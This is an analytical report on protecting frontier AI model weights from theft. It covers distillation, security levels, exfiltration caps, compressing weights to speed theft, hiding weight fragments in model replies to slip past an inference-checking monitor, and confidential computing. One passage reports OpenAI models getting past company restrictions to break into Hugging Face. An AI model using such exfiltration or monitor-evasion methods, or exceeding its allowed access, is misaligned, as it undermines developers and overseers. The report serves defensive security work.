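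A thief will try harder when the lead is longer. Suppose the developer's resistance S in Brolley and colleagues' model is $100 million. If the lead is three months, a rival would spend about $17 million on the attack and succeed 16 percent of the time. If it is twelve months, the rival would spend about $156 million and succeed 79 percent of the time. Spending rises ninefold for a prize four times as large because the smaller prize is barely worth attacking.

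A criminal who wanted to sell access to a stolen model might estimate the potential income from its developer's revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. Capturing one percent of that for three months would bring in about $160 million before costs. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues also judge that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that brought in this revenue. Most customers would therefore have little reason to take the legal risk of buying from a thief.

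A formula based on saved training costs doesn't work for an intelligence service that would never have trained its own model. The service's gain depends on what it can learn or break into with the stolen model, and no public figures exist for that.

### Distillation, a cheaper way to copy

A company can get some of a closed model's ability without its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions, such as programming problems, stores the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

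NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The three American agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around a ban on customers in China. When one route stopped working, they allegedly switched automatically to another.

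Data on this scale is cheap. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $200,000, less than a thousandth of the $500 million assumed above for a frontier model. The buyer still has to train its own model, which costs far more than the data. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

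China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that the United States was applying a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, also say the agencies provided no evidence.

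The advisory contains at least one error, in either its dates or its list of source models. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The error doesn't refute the broader accusation, and the Chinese reply defends distillation in general more than it denies that these companies did it.

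Distillation makes theft less worthwhile, especially for a rival developer, which can target exactly the skills its own model lacks. It is much less useful to someone who wants dangerous knowledge, because the original model will usually refuse to provide it. To counter distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, which would make the copied data less useful.

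The accusations, if true, also show strong demand for frontier capability among companies that can't buy it openly. Six companies taking this much trouble to collect a model's answers would presumably value its weights even more. But they apparently got much of what they wanted without stealing the weights, and a break-in would be far riskier and harder to defend in public.

### Free models a few months behind

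A criminal can run an open-weight model in private and train away its refusals, which is free, usually legal, and covers most of what stolen weights would allow. The remaining reason to steal weights is that the best closed model is more capable than the best open-weight one.

That difference varies with the task, and Mozilla notes that it resets with every release cycle. Weights are therefore probably worth most when a model is finished and lose value until an open-weight model matches it. A three-month lead means little to a fraudster who wants convincing emails, since older models already write them well. Someone looking for unknown software flaws might care much more about the six- or seven-month lead that Barry found for hacking, because the best model may find flaws that others miss.

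The value of stolen weights also depends on which free models the thief is willing to use. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a rival didn't trust Chinese models and would use only Ergo, the estimate above would rise from $119 million to about $230 million.

The table shows how well each substitute serves the different motives for theft.

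| Motive for theft | Distillation | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Saving training costs | Good, for skills the thief can ask about | Good, unless the thief needs the newest model |
| Military or intelligence use | Partial, since the developer may notice the requests | Partial, because of the longer lag in hacking |
| Removing safeguards | Poor, since the original refuses dangerous requests | Good, up to the open model's ability |
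| Finding a particular model's weaknesses | Partial, since some attacks work on similar models | Partial, for the same reason |
| Speeding up AI research | Partial, and only from released models | Partial, since the best models help most |

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If so, distillation has helped keep open-weight models close to the frontier, and stopping it could lengthen American companies' lead. That would also make their weights more worth stealing, because the open-weight alternatives would be further behind.

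### Models that outsiders can't use

Each of these leads is the gap between open-weight models and closed models that the public can use. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

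Outsiders can't buy access to an unreleased model or distil it, and it may be a long time before an open-weight model matches it. The twelve-month row in the estimate is a guess at how long that lead might last. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous therefore makes the weights more valuable to a thief, although it also protects the public from misuse by ordinary customers.

An unreleased model may be worth most to a rival laboratory. Suppose the rival spends $500 million a month on research, and the stolen model lets its researchers work 50 percent faster for six months. They would do nine months' work in six, and the extra three months would be worth $1.5 billion, about three times the largest value in the table. The spending, speedup and duration are invented, and chips might limit the rival's progress more than ideas do. Still, a model that is good at AI research could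 be worth much more than it cost to train, and the rival could stay ahead even after the model is out of date.

As a partial offset, a company that doesn't serve a model to customers can keep fewer copies of it on fewer machines, which should make the model easier to protect.

### What has anyone stolen so far?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No theft of a complete closed frontier model appears to have become public in the year since, though the Fireworks AI attackers got some customers' incomplete weights.

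RAND counts one definite and one arguable case of a leading model's weights leaking permanently. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from people with permission to use the weights, like several of the credit bureau cases, and neither leaker seems to have made money from it. The leaks are better evidence of what happens when a developer shares its weights widely than of how hard it is to steal them by breaking in.

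The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer did not involve model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began copying its files in 2022 while being recruited by a young Chinese technology company. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding also founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that it could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

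A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In October the American government sanctioned Ding's company, a Chinese start-up investor and that investor's funds. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

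The stolen files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. For a company that wants to build its own models, this knowledge may be worth more than one finished model because it stays useful for longer. It is also far easier to carry, since the text of 2,000 pages takes up perhaps ten megabytes, about a hundred-thousandth of a terabyte. So Ding's theft of documents doesn't show that weights are well protected or unwanted.

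The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, the uploads continued for about a year at one of the world's most technically capable companies.

### What can the absence of known thefts prove?

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence about how often thefts happen, because the record is so short. Suppose five leading developers have each had closed models worth stealing for three years, for a total of 15 company-years. With no known thefts in that time, the rate of publicly confirmed thefts is probably below 0.2 per company per year, since a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95 percent of the time. If only one theft in ten became public, the same record would be consistent with up to two thefts per company per year.

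The chance that a theft becomes public depends on the thief. An activist who posts the weights online reveals the theft immediately, so there have almost certainly been no such thefts of a leading closed model. A company that sold a copied model would risk discovery as soon as the original developer tested it. An intelligence service that used the weights only on its own machines might never reveal the theft. The developer might not notice it, or might have no legal duty to disclose it. In the Equifax case, the public knows who allegedly took the data only because American prosecutors decided to bring charges.

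If no state has stolen a frontier model, the reason could be that the defences worked or that states had easier ways to get similar capability. The second explanation would be less reassuring about the future. Distillation can replace theft only while the best models are public, and open-weight models can replace it only while they are no more than a few months behind the best. By late 2026, the leading companies were holding back models for which neither substitute was available.

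## Can the protection of model weights withstand a state?

A state that wants a leading company's unreleased model would probably have to steal it. These companies' defences seem strong enough to stop most criminals, but probably not a state that made the theft a priority.

Most discussion of this subject uses definitions from RAND (2024), which sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and defences into five security levels (SL). Each security level should stop the attack class with the same number. The table summarises the attack classes, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints them in full.

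| Class | Staff and time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Independent hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate or industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | $10 million | Many state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
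| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their few top priorities |

Insiders also count as OC3. They have much less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, but they start with access. The higher security levels are defined more cautiously. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 ones.

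### How effort might rise with the prize

The budget rises from each class to the next by factors of 10, 100, 10 and then 100, so an attacker's effort may jump at certain points as the prize grows. In Brolley and colleagues' model, a hacker never spends more than about 37 percent of the prize. By that rule, the full OC4 budget makes sense only for a prize of at least $27 million, and the full OC5 budget only for one of at least $2.7 billion. The earlier estimates put a stolen model's value to a rival developer at $119 million to $476 million, which would easily justify an OC4 operation but not a full OC5 one.

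A state may try harder to steal model weights than a rival developer would, because what it gains has no market price and it has already paid for many of its tools. RAND notes that a state can reuse a secret software flaw in several operations, so each attack costs much less than finding the flaw did.

States are also limited in how many operations they can run. The most capable ones can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones. A state would therefore use an OC5 operation on a frontier model only if the model were among the secrets it wanted most. A modest rise in the model's value could make it one of them.

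Suppose again that the developer's resistance in Brolley and colleagues' model is $100 million. An OC3 operation that spends its whole budget succeeds about 1 percent of the time, an OC4 operation about 10 percent, and an OC5 operation almost always. To reduce the OC5 operation's chance of success to 10 percent, the developer would need about 95 times as much resistance. At the original $100 million, ten separate OC4 operations against the same developer would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

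### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 methods that an attacker could use to get closer to the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Hiding a back door in a security product |
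| Going around access controls | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier's equipment |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing staff, or getting a spy hired |

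Twelve of the 38 methods are in the physical and human categories, so a company with flawless software could still lose its model.

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to judge how feasible each method was. They scored how likely a single operation of each class was to carry out each method, on a scale of 1 to 5. Eight methods got the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 and a higher one for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals might overlook those eight.

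The experts imagined an average technology company with SL1 protection and counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores don't give the chance of stealing a frontier model. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and each published score is a rough centre of opinion. They agreed much less about states than about amateurs. The scores for states may be too low, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

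The experts disagreed even more about defences. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company's security level is therefore closer to expert opinion than to measurement.

### How well protected are the leading companies?

Several AI companies have policies that promise stronger security for more dangerous models. In 2024 RAND found that these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Anthropic has since given its own, more detailed account of its defences. It announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, as part of a set of protections aimed mainly at attackers other than states.

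Outside assessments are few and informal. Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated in a May 2025 talk that most frontier developers had just about finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids. The estimate was a personal one, and Thiergart co-leads a project to bring about SL5.

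On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. The rating comes from unnamed people, so outsiders can't check how the reviewers reached it.

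If both assessments are about right, the leading companies gained less than one level in 19 months. SL3 already calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger. By contrast, even the largest firms in Baksy and Caratelli's model put less than half a percent of their workforce into security. So a company can spend far more on security than its size would predict and still be unable to keep out a state.

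### Why the top level will take years

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected some of the work to take years. Much of the difficulty is that AI companies rely on other people's products. SL5 requires nearly all hardware and software to come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail even the SL4 review, because it includes so many components from elsewhere.

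The rules for staff are just as hard to meet. Thiergart argues that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff aren't US citizens, and that the strict separation of information in secret government programmes would slow research too much. AI companies therefore can't simply copy how governments protect secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies that may eventually need the top levels start planning now for the slowest parts, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers.

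Some of this work has begun. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. In May 2025, project co-leader Lisa Thiergart wanted American companies to have the option of Security Level 5 (SL5) within three years. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* also gives 2028 as the target for protecting frontier developers against states. The first version of a standard appeared in May 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*). Companies would still have to implement it, and someone would have to test the result.

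Private companies may not pay for SL5 without outside pressure or help. If the theft of a model would mostly harm other people, its developer has too little reason to protect it. Firms that bear only part of the cost of a data breach have the same weak incentive. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage, with a draft that analyses the threats future guidelines for AI data centres will have to address (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*).

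### Few copies and few people

Model weights are in some ways easier to defend than a credit bureau's files. A bureau has to let thousands of clients look up records, but an AI company's customers need only the model's replies. Very few people need to read the weights file itself, and the company can keep it in a few places.

Weights are also easier to protect than the research behind them, partly because nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights and pass it on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the techniques that make AI models better or cheaper to train. These techniques are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and a researcher can give one away in a short conversation.

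The risk of theft depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing them. With 1,000 such people, the chance of a theft within a year is 63 percent. With 20, the most RAND allows at SL3, it is 2 percent. If copying also requires two people, and each decides independently whether to steal, the chance falls to about 0.02 percent. Some of the experts insisted on cutting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought that was neither necessary nor practical.

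Researchers can do most of their work without reading the raw weights. One arrangement RAND suggests lets them run any code on a secure machine but limits each researcher to one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 167 years to remove a two-terabyte model. But RAND would allow perhaps 50 such accounts, and an intruder who controlled them all could finish in 40 months. The quotas therefore work well against a single insider but less well against an attacker who controls much of the network.

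### How long would it take to copy the file?

Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, a thief can copy a two-terabyte model in about 4.4 hours. If the company allows only 100 gigabytes a day to leave its network, the same theft takes 20 days. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent each day, the thief still has an 82 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. A cap therefore helps only modestly unless it is very tight or the company is good at spotting intruders.

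At SL4, RAND suggests that the hardware holding the weights should physically limit everything that leaves to perhaps 5 percent of the model's size per year, so a full copy would take 20 years. But replies to customers have to leave too. If OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users each received ten replies a week of about 200 words, that would be roughly two terabytes of text a day. For a two-terabyte model, a 5 percent cap would allow 100 gigabytes a year. Such a cap could suit a model for internal use, but not one that serves the public on that scale. RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

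A thief who accepts an imperfect copy and repairs it later has much less data to move, which could shorten a theft from months to days, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). RAND had already advised companies to set their caps as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. At a tenth of the size, the 20-day theft would take two days.

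Brown and colleagues tested three defences:

- They trained a model so that its weights were harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 percent.
- They changed the weights at intervals in ways that left the model's behaviour the same, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker could undo this for a single layer of the model at little cost, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.
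- They hid a mark in the weights that recorded when and where the company had stored that copy. The mark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived some further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

They considered the hidden mark the most promising of the three because it is cheap and fairly durable. It doesn't prevent theft, but it would help a developer prove that a rival was using its model and find out which site had leaked it. It would do little against an intelligence service that never let anyone else see the copy.

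### Looking for stolen weights in ordinary replies

An intruder who controls the machines that run a model could hide pieces of the weights in the model's replies to customers. An accomplice with an ordinary account could then collect them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each partly at random. The random choices come from a starting number called a seed. With the same prompt and the same seed, the model should give almost the same reply every time, so an intruder who hides data in a reply has to change some of its tokens.

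In the scheme, the company logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, trusted server picks some replies at random, runs the same model over them and checks whether the model would have produced those tokens. This is faster than generating the reply again, because the server can check all the tokens at once.

Even replies that nobody has tampered with don't always match exactly, because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, rounding could change which token was chosen about 2 percent of the time. The check has to tolerate these differences, so the intruder can hide data in them.

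Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what an intruder could otherwise have sent. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

False alarms could still be a problem. The paper gives their rate as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. A terabyte of text is roughly 200 billion tokens, so if the rate applies to each token and the server checks them all, there would be up to 2 billion false alarms a day at the higher rate and 20 million at the lower one. No security team could investigate that many by hand, but the company could respond automatically, for example by regenerating a suspicious reply before sending it.

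The scheme also assumes the intruder can't tamper with the logs or the checking server, and can't take the weights out another way, such as on a stolen disk. For these reasons, Rinberg and colleagues say it can't protect weights on its own.

The table combines these limits for a two-terabyte model, again with a 1 percent chance of discovery each day. It assumes that the thief uses all the outgoing data the limit allows and that the 0.5 percent result would hold for a frontier model.

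| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take the full file | Time if a tenth is enough | Chance of taking that tenth unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | Over 99.9% |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 2 days | 98% |
| 100 gigabytes a day, with replies checked | 11 years | 400 days | 2% |
| 5 percent of the model's size a year | 20 years | 2 years | Under 0.1% |

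Delaying a thief does more to protect model weights than it does for most secrets. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading closed models, so a thief who needed 400 days to steal a model's weights would probably end up with something no better than a free model. Delay would protect an unreleased model less well if its lead over open-weight models were longer.

### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

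A company can encrypt weights while it stores or moves them, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls the machine may then be able to copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the chip decrypt the weights in a sealed-off area that even the machine's administrator can't read. That area runs only approved code, which sends out only the model's replies.

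RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips and didn't protect against someone with physical access to them. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked it fourth in importance among AI security measures, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The module would resemble the devices that guard the internet's most sensitive encryption keys. It would run the model inside a sealed case and have no function for releasing the weights.

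Both approaches replace many possible weaknesses with a few in the hardware. This is worthwhile if experts can examine the hardware thoroughly. But a flaw in a chip is harder to repair than one in software, and it would probably affect every site that used the chip.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes whole buildings designed to SL5 for running trained models. They would use one-way data links, strict separation between parts of the system, and mathematical proofs that key components work as intended. RAND says such a centre can be built today with proven technology, a much more optimistic view of SL5 than it held two years earlier. It is more optimistic partly because the proposal covers a narrower task, with fixed software, few outside connections and hardly anyone allowed inside. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot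 projects, not for general use.

A developer that built a sealed building with fixed software to protect its model would still have to train the model and experiment on it somewhere else. Researchers need more freedom than such a building allows, so the copies they use would probably become the easiest to steal.

### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

AI models can find software flaws that people have missed. Thiergart mentions a May 2025 case in which someone used an OpenAI model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Attackers and defenders can both use this ability, and who gains more probably depends on how much software there is to search.

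In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when both sides search harder for software flaws, the attacker benefits at first, and the defender benefits once few flaws remain. AI could help the defender find nearly every flaw in the small amount of software that guards the weights. But suppose the rest of the company's software has 1,000 flaws, and AI raises the number each side finds from 50 to 200. The number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses would rise from about 48 to 160. In that case, AI would make the weights' own protections more secure while making the company's ordinary network easier to attack. This supports RAND's advice to reduce the software around the weights to an amount that experts can check in full.

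Frontier developers also get the best tools first, because open-weight models are months behind at hacking and the companies' strongest models are unreleased. A developer can use a new model to search its own systems for vulnerabilities before any outsider has the same ability. This helps only if the company also fixes what it finds. Under SL3, a company has two days to install critical updates on staff devices and seven days to install them on the systems that run its services.

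The same companies may be adding flaws faster than before. *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI-generated code can speed up the release of vulnerable software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that AI coding assistants with wide access to a company's code may show secrets to employees who shouldn't see them, and that an attacker could tamper with training data so that a model later leaks information.

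A model could also attack the company that runs it. OpenAI's models got past the company's restrictions when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, but the incident still supports Thiergart's advice to treat AI models as a new kind of insider threat. Like an employee, a model running in a data centre starts with some access, and it may run as thousands of copies.

AI may also narrow the gap between criminals and states. The attack classes date from 2024 and describe effort mainly in people and money. If AI did nine-tenths of the work in an OC4 operation, ten people could do in a year what used to take 100, and a criminal group could recruit that many. The group still couldn't tap a country's phone network or count on legal protection, as a state can. But a company at SL3 may be less safe from criminals than its rating suggests. The criminals Verizon and Anthropic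 studied showed little sign of this change up to February 2026.

AI probably helps the defenders of a small, closed site more than its attackers, provided the site's software stays small and the company repairs flaws quickly. It helps much less against bribery, planted employees or flaws built into chips, which a state can use instead of software flaws. The defenders' advantage would also shrink after one successful theft, because the thief could then use the same model to search for the next way in.

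## Would splitting, shrinking or devaluing the target help?

An organisation that can't defend a valuable target may be able to reduce what an attacker would gain from it. It could divide what it holds among several stores, hold less, or make a stolen copy of little use. These measures are easier to apply to personal data than to model weights.

### Splitting a store of data

In Brolley and colleagues' model, a hacker succeeds with probability 1 − S/V, where S is the store's resistance and V is the prize. A store with a resistance of 1 and a prize of 8 therefore has an expected loss of 7. The table shows the effect of dividing that store into eight equal parts.

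| Arrangement | Prize per store | Resistance per store | Chance of success | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 8 | 1 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Eight stores that share the original resistance | 1 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Eight stores with half the original resistance each | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 4 |
| Eight stores with the full original resistance each | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the owner divides the security along with the data, the total loss stays at 7. Splitting helps only if each part gets more than its share of the resistance. That is realistic for protections that are easy to repeat, such as requiring a second proof of identity at every login, but less so for a team of specialists, who can't give each of eight databases the attention they used to give one.

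Splitting might also help if each extra unit of resistance costs a store more than the last. Suppose a store pays half the square of the number of units it buys, so 4 units cost 8. With the same total budget, eight independent stores could spend 1 each and get about 1.4 units each, or 11.3 in total. But in Brolley and colleagues' model, platforms bid against one another for security, so eight stores buying half a unit each would still pay 8 in total for 4 units. Splitting therefore saves money only if the rising cost comes from something within each store, such as the complexity of a large system.

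Small data stores may also be less well protected. Geer and colleagues cite research in which smaller financial firms suffered larger direct losses from security incidents than bigger ones, possibly because they invested less in protection.

The parts must also be separate enough that breaching one doesn't give access to the others. Equifax's attackers reached 48 more databases with one set of stolen passwords, so dividing the data achieved very little. Brolley and colleagues warn that when several companies share a security system, one successful hack exposes everything the system protects. They don't object to companies sharing information about attacks, but advise against relying on the same software, procedures and security suppliers.

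### One platform or two?

Brolley and colleagues also compare a market with one platform to a market with two, where a client decides how to divide assets between the platforms. The table shows the results of their formulas for two equally good platforms, each with its own free unit of security, when a successful hacker steals half of what a platform holds.

| | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|
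| Chance that an attack on a platform succeeds, with total assets of 8 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| The same, with total assets of 24 | 37.5% | 47.2% |
| Expected theft, with total assets of 24 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Chance that hackers breach every platform, with total assets of 24 | 37.5% | 22% |

In the smaller market, the extra free unit of security makes two platforms safer. When total assets exceed 10, the single platform is safer because it collects higher fees and spends more of them on security. When total assets are 24, the client expects to lose more to theft with two platforms but is still better off, because the fee is half as high and a breach usually takes only part of the client's assets. In the model, the harm from a theft is the square of the amount stolen, so two separate thefts of 6 do half as much harm as one of 12.

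This result is less general than it sounds. The fees in the larger market exceed the value of the assets, and the client pays them only because the model requires the transaction to go ahead. A client who paid the same fee either way and cared only about the average loss would prefer the single platform.

Brolley and colleagues suggest that clients could be safer and better off than under a monopoly if a regulator broke up a large platform and set a minimum level of security spending. The platforms themselves would rather merge, since one platform earns at least as much as two combined.

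However, dividing data among more companies doesn't always leave each with less of it. The three big American credit bureaus each have a file on most of the country's adults, so a thief has three chances to steal much the same data. Breaking one bureau into three similar companies would increase the danger unless each took different people's files.

### Losing everything at once

Splitting records among independent stores makes losing all of them at once much less likely, even if the average loss stays the same. If a single store has a 10 percent chance each year of losing all its records, it loses a tenth of them a year on average, but it does so by losing everything about once a decade. Ten smaller stores with the same risk would also lose a tenth on average, but if they were independent, they would almost never all fail in the same year.

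Losing a whole dataset can do more than ten times the harm of losing a tenth of it. Banks can replace a million cards fairly quickly, but replacing 100 million might take months. When thieves know the personal details of half the adults in a country, businesses can no longer rely on those details to verify anyone's identity, even for people whose records weren't stolen.

On the other hand, the ten separate stores have a 65 percent chance of at least one breach each year. Splitting is still worthwhile for customer records, because each breach leaves most people's records unexposed. But it would increase the risk to a secret that every store held in full, since a single breach would reveal it.

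### Deleting old records

Deleting data reduces the prize without weakening the defence. In Brolley and colleagues' model, with S at 1, cutting the prize by three-quarters, from 8 to 2, lowers the hacker's chance of success from 87.5 to 50 percent and the expected loss by about 86 percent, from 7 to 1. If attackers can't tell that the store has shrunk, they will try just as hard as before, and the expected loss will fall by only three-quarters.

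Many companies could delete much of the data they hold. In 2023 thieves took about 7.9 million driver's licence numbers from Latitude, a lender in Australia and New Zealand, and SecurityWeek reports that only 3.2 million of them came from the previous ten years. Of another 6.1 million stolen records, 5.7 million dated from 2013 or earlier. If Latitude had deleted everything after ten years, the thieves would have found roughly a quarter as many records.

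The October 2024 breach at the French telecoms company Free and its mobile business, Free Mobile, also involved old records. The attacker reached data on 24 million subscriber contracts, according to *Data breach* (2026), a notice from the French privacy regulator, CNIL. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Data breach* reports that Free Mobile had no process for keeping only what its accounts required and deleting the rest. Free Mobile had held millions of subscribers' details for more than a decade, according to Page's *AI Autopsy* (2026).

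A count of the former customers in a breach can exaggerate how many people deletion would have protected. AT&T (2024) found data on about 7.6 million current and 65.4 million former account holders in a file that criminals had released, so about 90 percent were former customers. But the data seemed to date from 2019 or earlier, and some of the former customers probably still had accounts when someone copied it.

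These cases show how much old data the thieves found, but they don't show whether companies that delete more data suffer fewer attacks. A thief who wants recent records may be just as interested in a company that deletes old ones.

A company can delete former customers' licence numbers and lose little, but other data is harder to give up. A credit bureau needs years of repayment history to judge a borrower. An AI company that deletes chats after a day can't offer long-term memory or train on those chats, and may struggle to investigate misuse discovered a month later.

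### Sending less to AI companies

Users could also leave personal details out of their prompts. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how many of these details users could remove without making the replies worse. The study used 315 real prompts, each with at least three personal details, and 218 medical and legal exam questions. For each prompt, a program removed as many details as it could, then restored them step by step, sometimes in vaguer form ("a city in the US" for "New York"), until the reply was as useful as the reply to the original prompt.

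On the real prompts, GPT-5 could do without 85.7 percent of the details and needed only a vaguer version of another 8.6 percent. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could do without only 19.3 percent. More capable models seem better at answering without the details.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what users could achieve today. The program tests a shortened prompt by comparing the reply it gets with the reply to the full prompt, so the AI company has already received everything. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to choose what to remove without this testing, the models tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them. The method also targets personal details, so a prompt about an unannounced merger could still be worth stealing with the names removed.

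Running the model on the user's own phone or computer avoids sending the prompt anywhere. A thief would then have to break into devices one by one, or find a flaw that many of them share. But a phone can run only a small model, which will do worse on difficult tasks. Every customer's device would also hold the model's weights, so a developer couldn't run its best model this way if it wanted to protect that model from theft.

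### Making stolen data less useful

SC Media's *Devalue data, deter cybercriminals* describes two ways to make a stolen database nearly worthless to a thief. In tokenisation, a company replaces each sensitive number with a meaningless substitute and stores the list that matches substitutes to originals somewhere else. In the other, the company encrypts the data and has another organisation hold the keys. David Burg of the accounting firm PwC calls this "separating the lock from the key". The article reports security professionals' opinions and doesn't measure whether either method reduces attacks.

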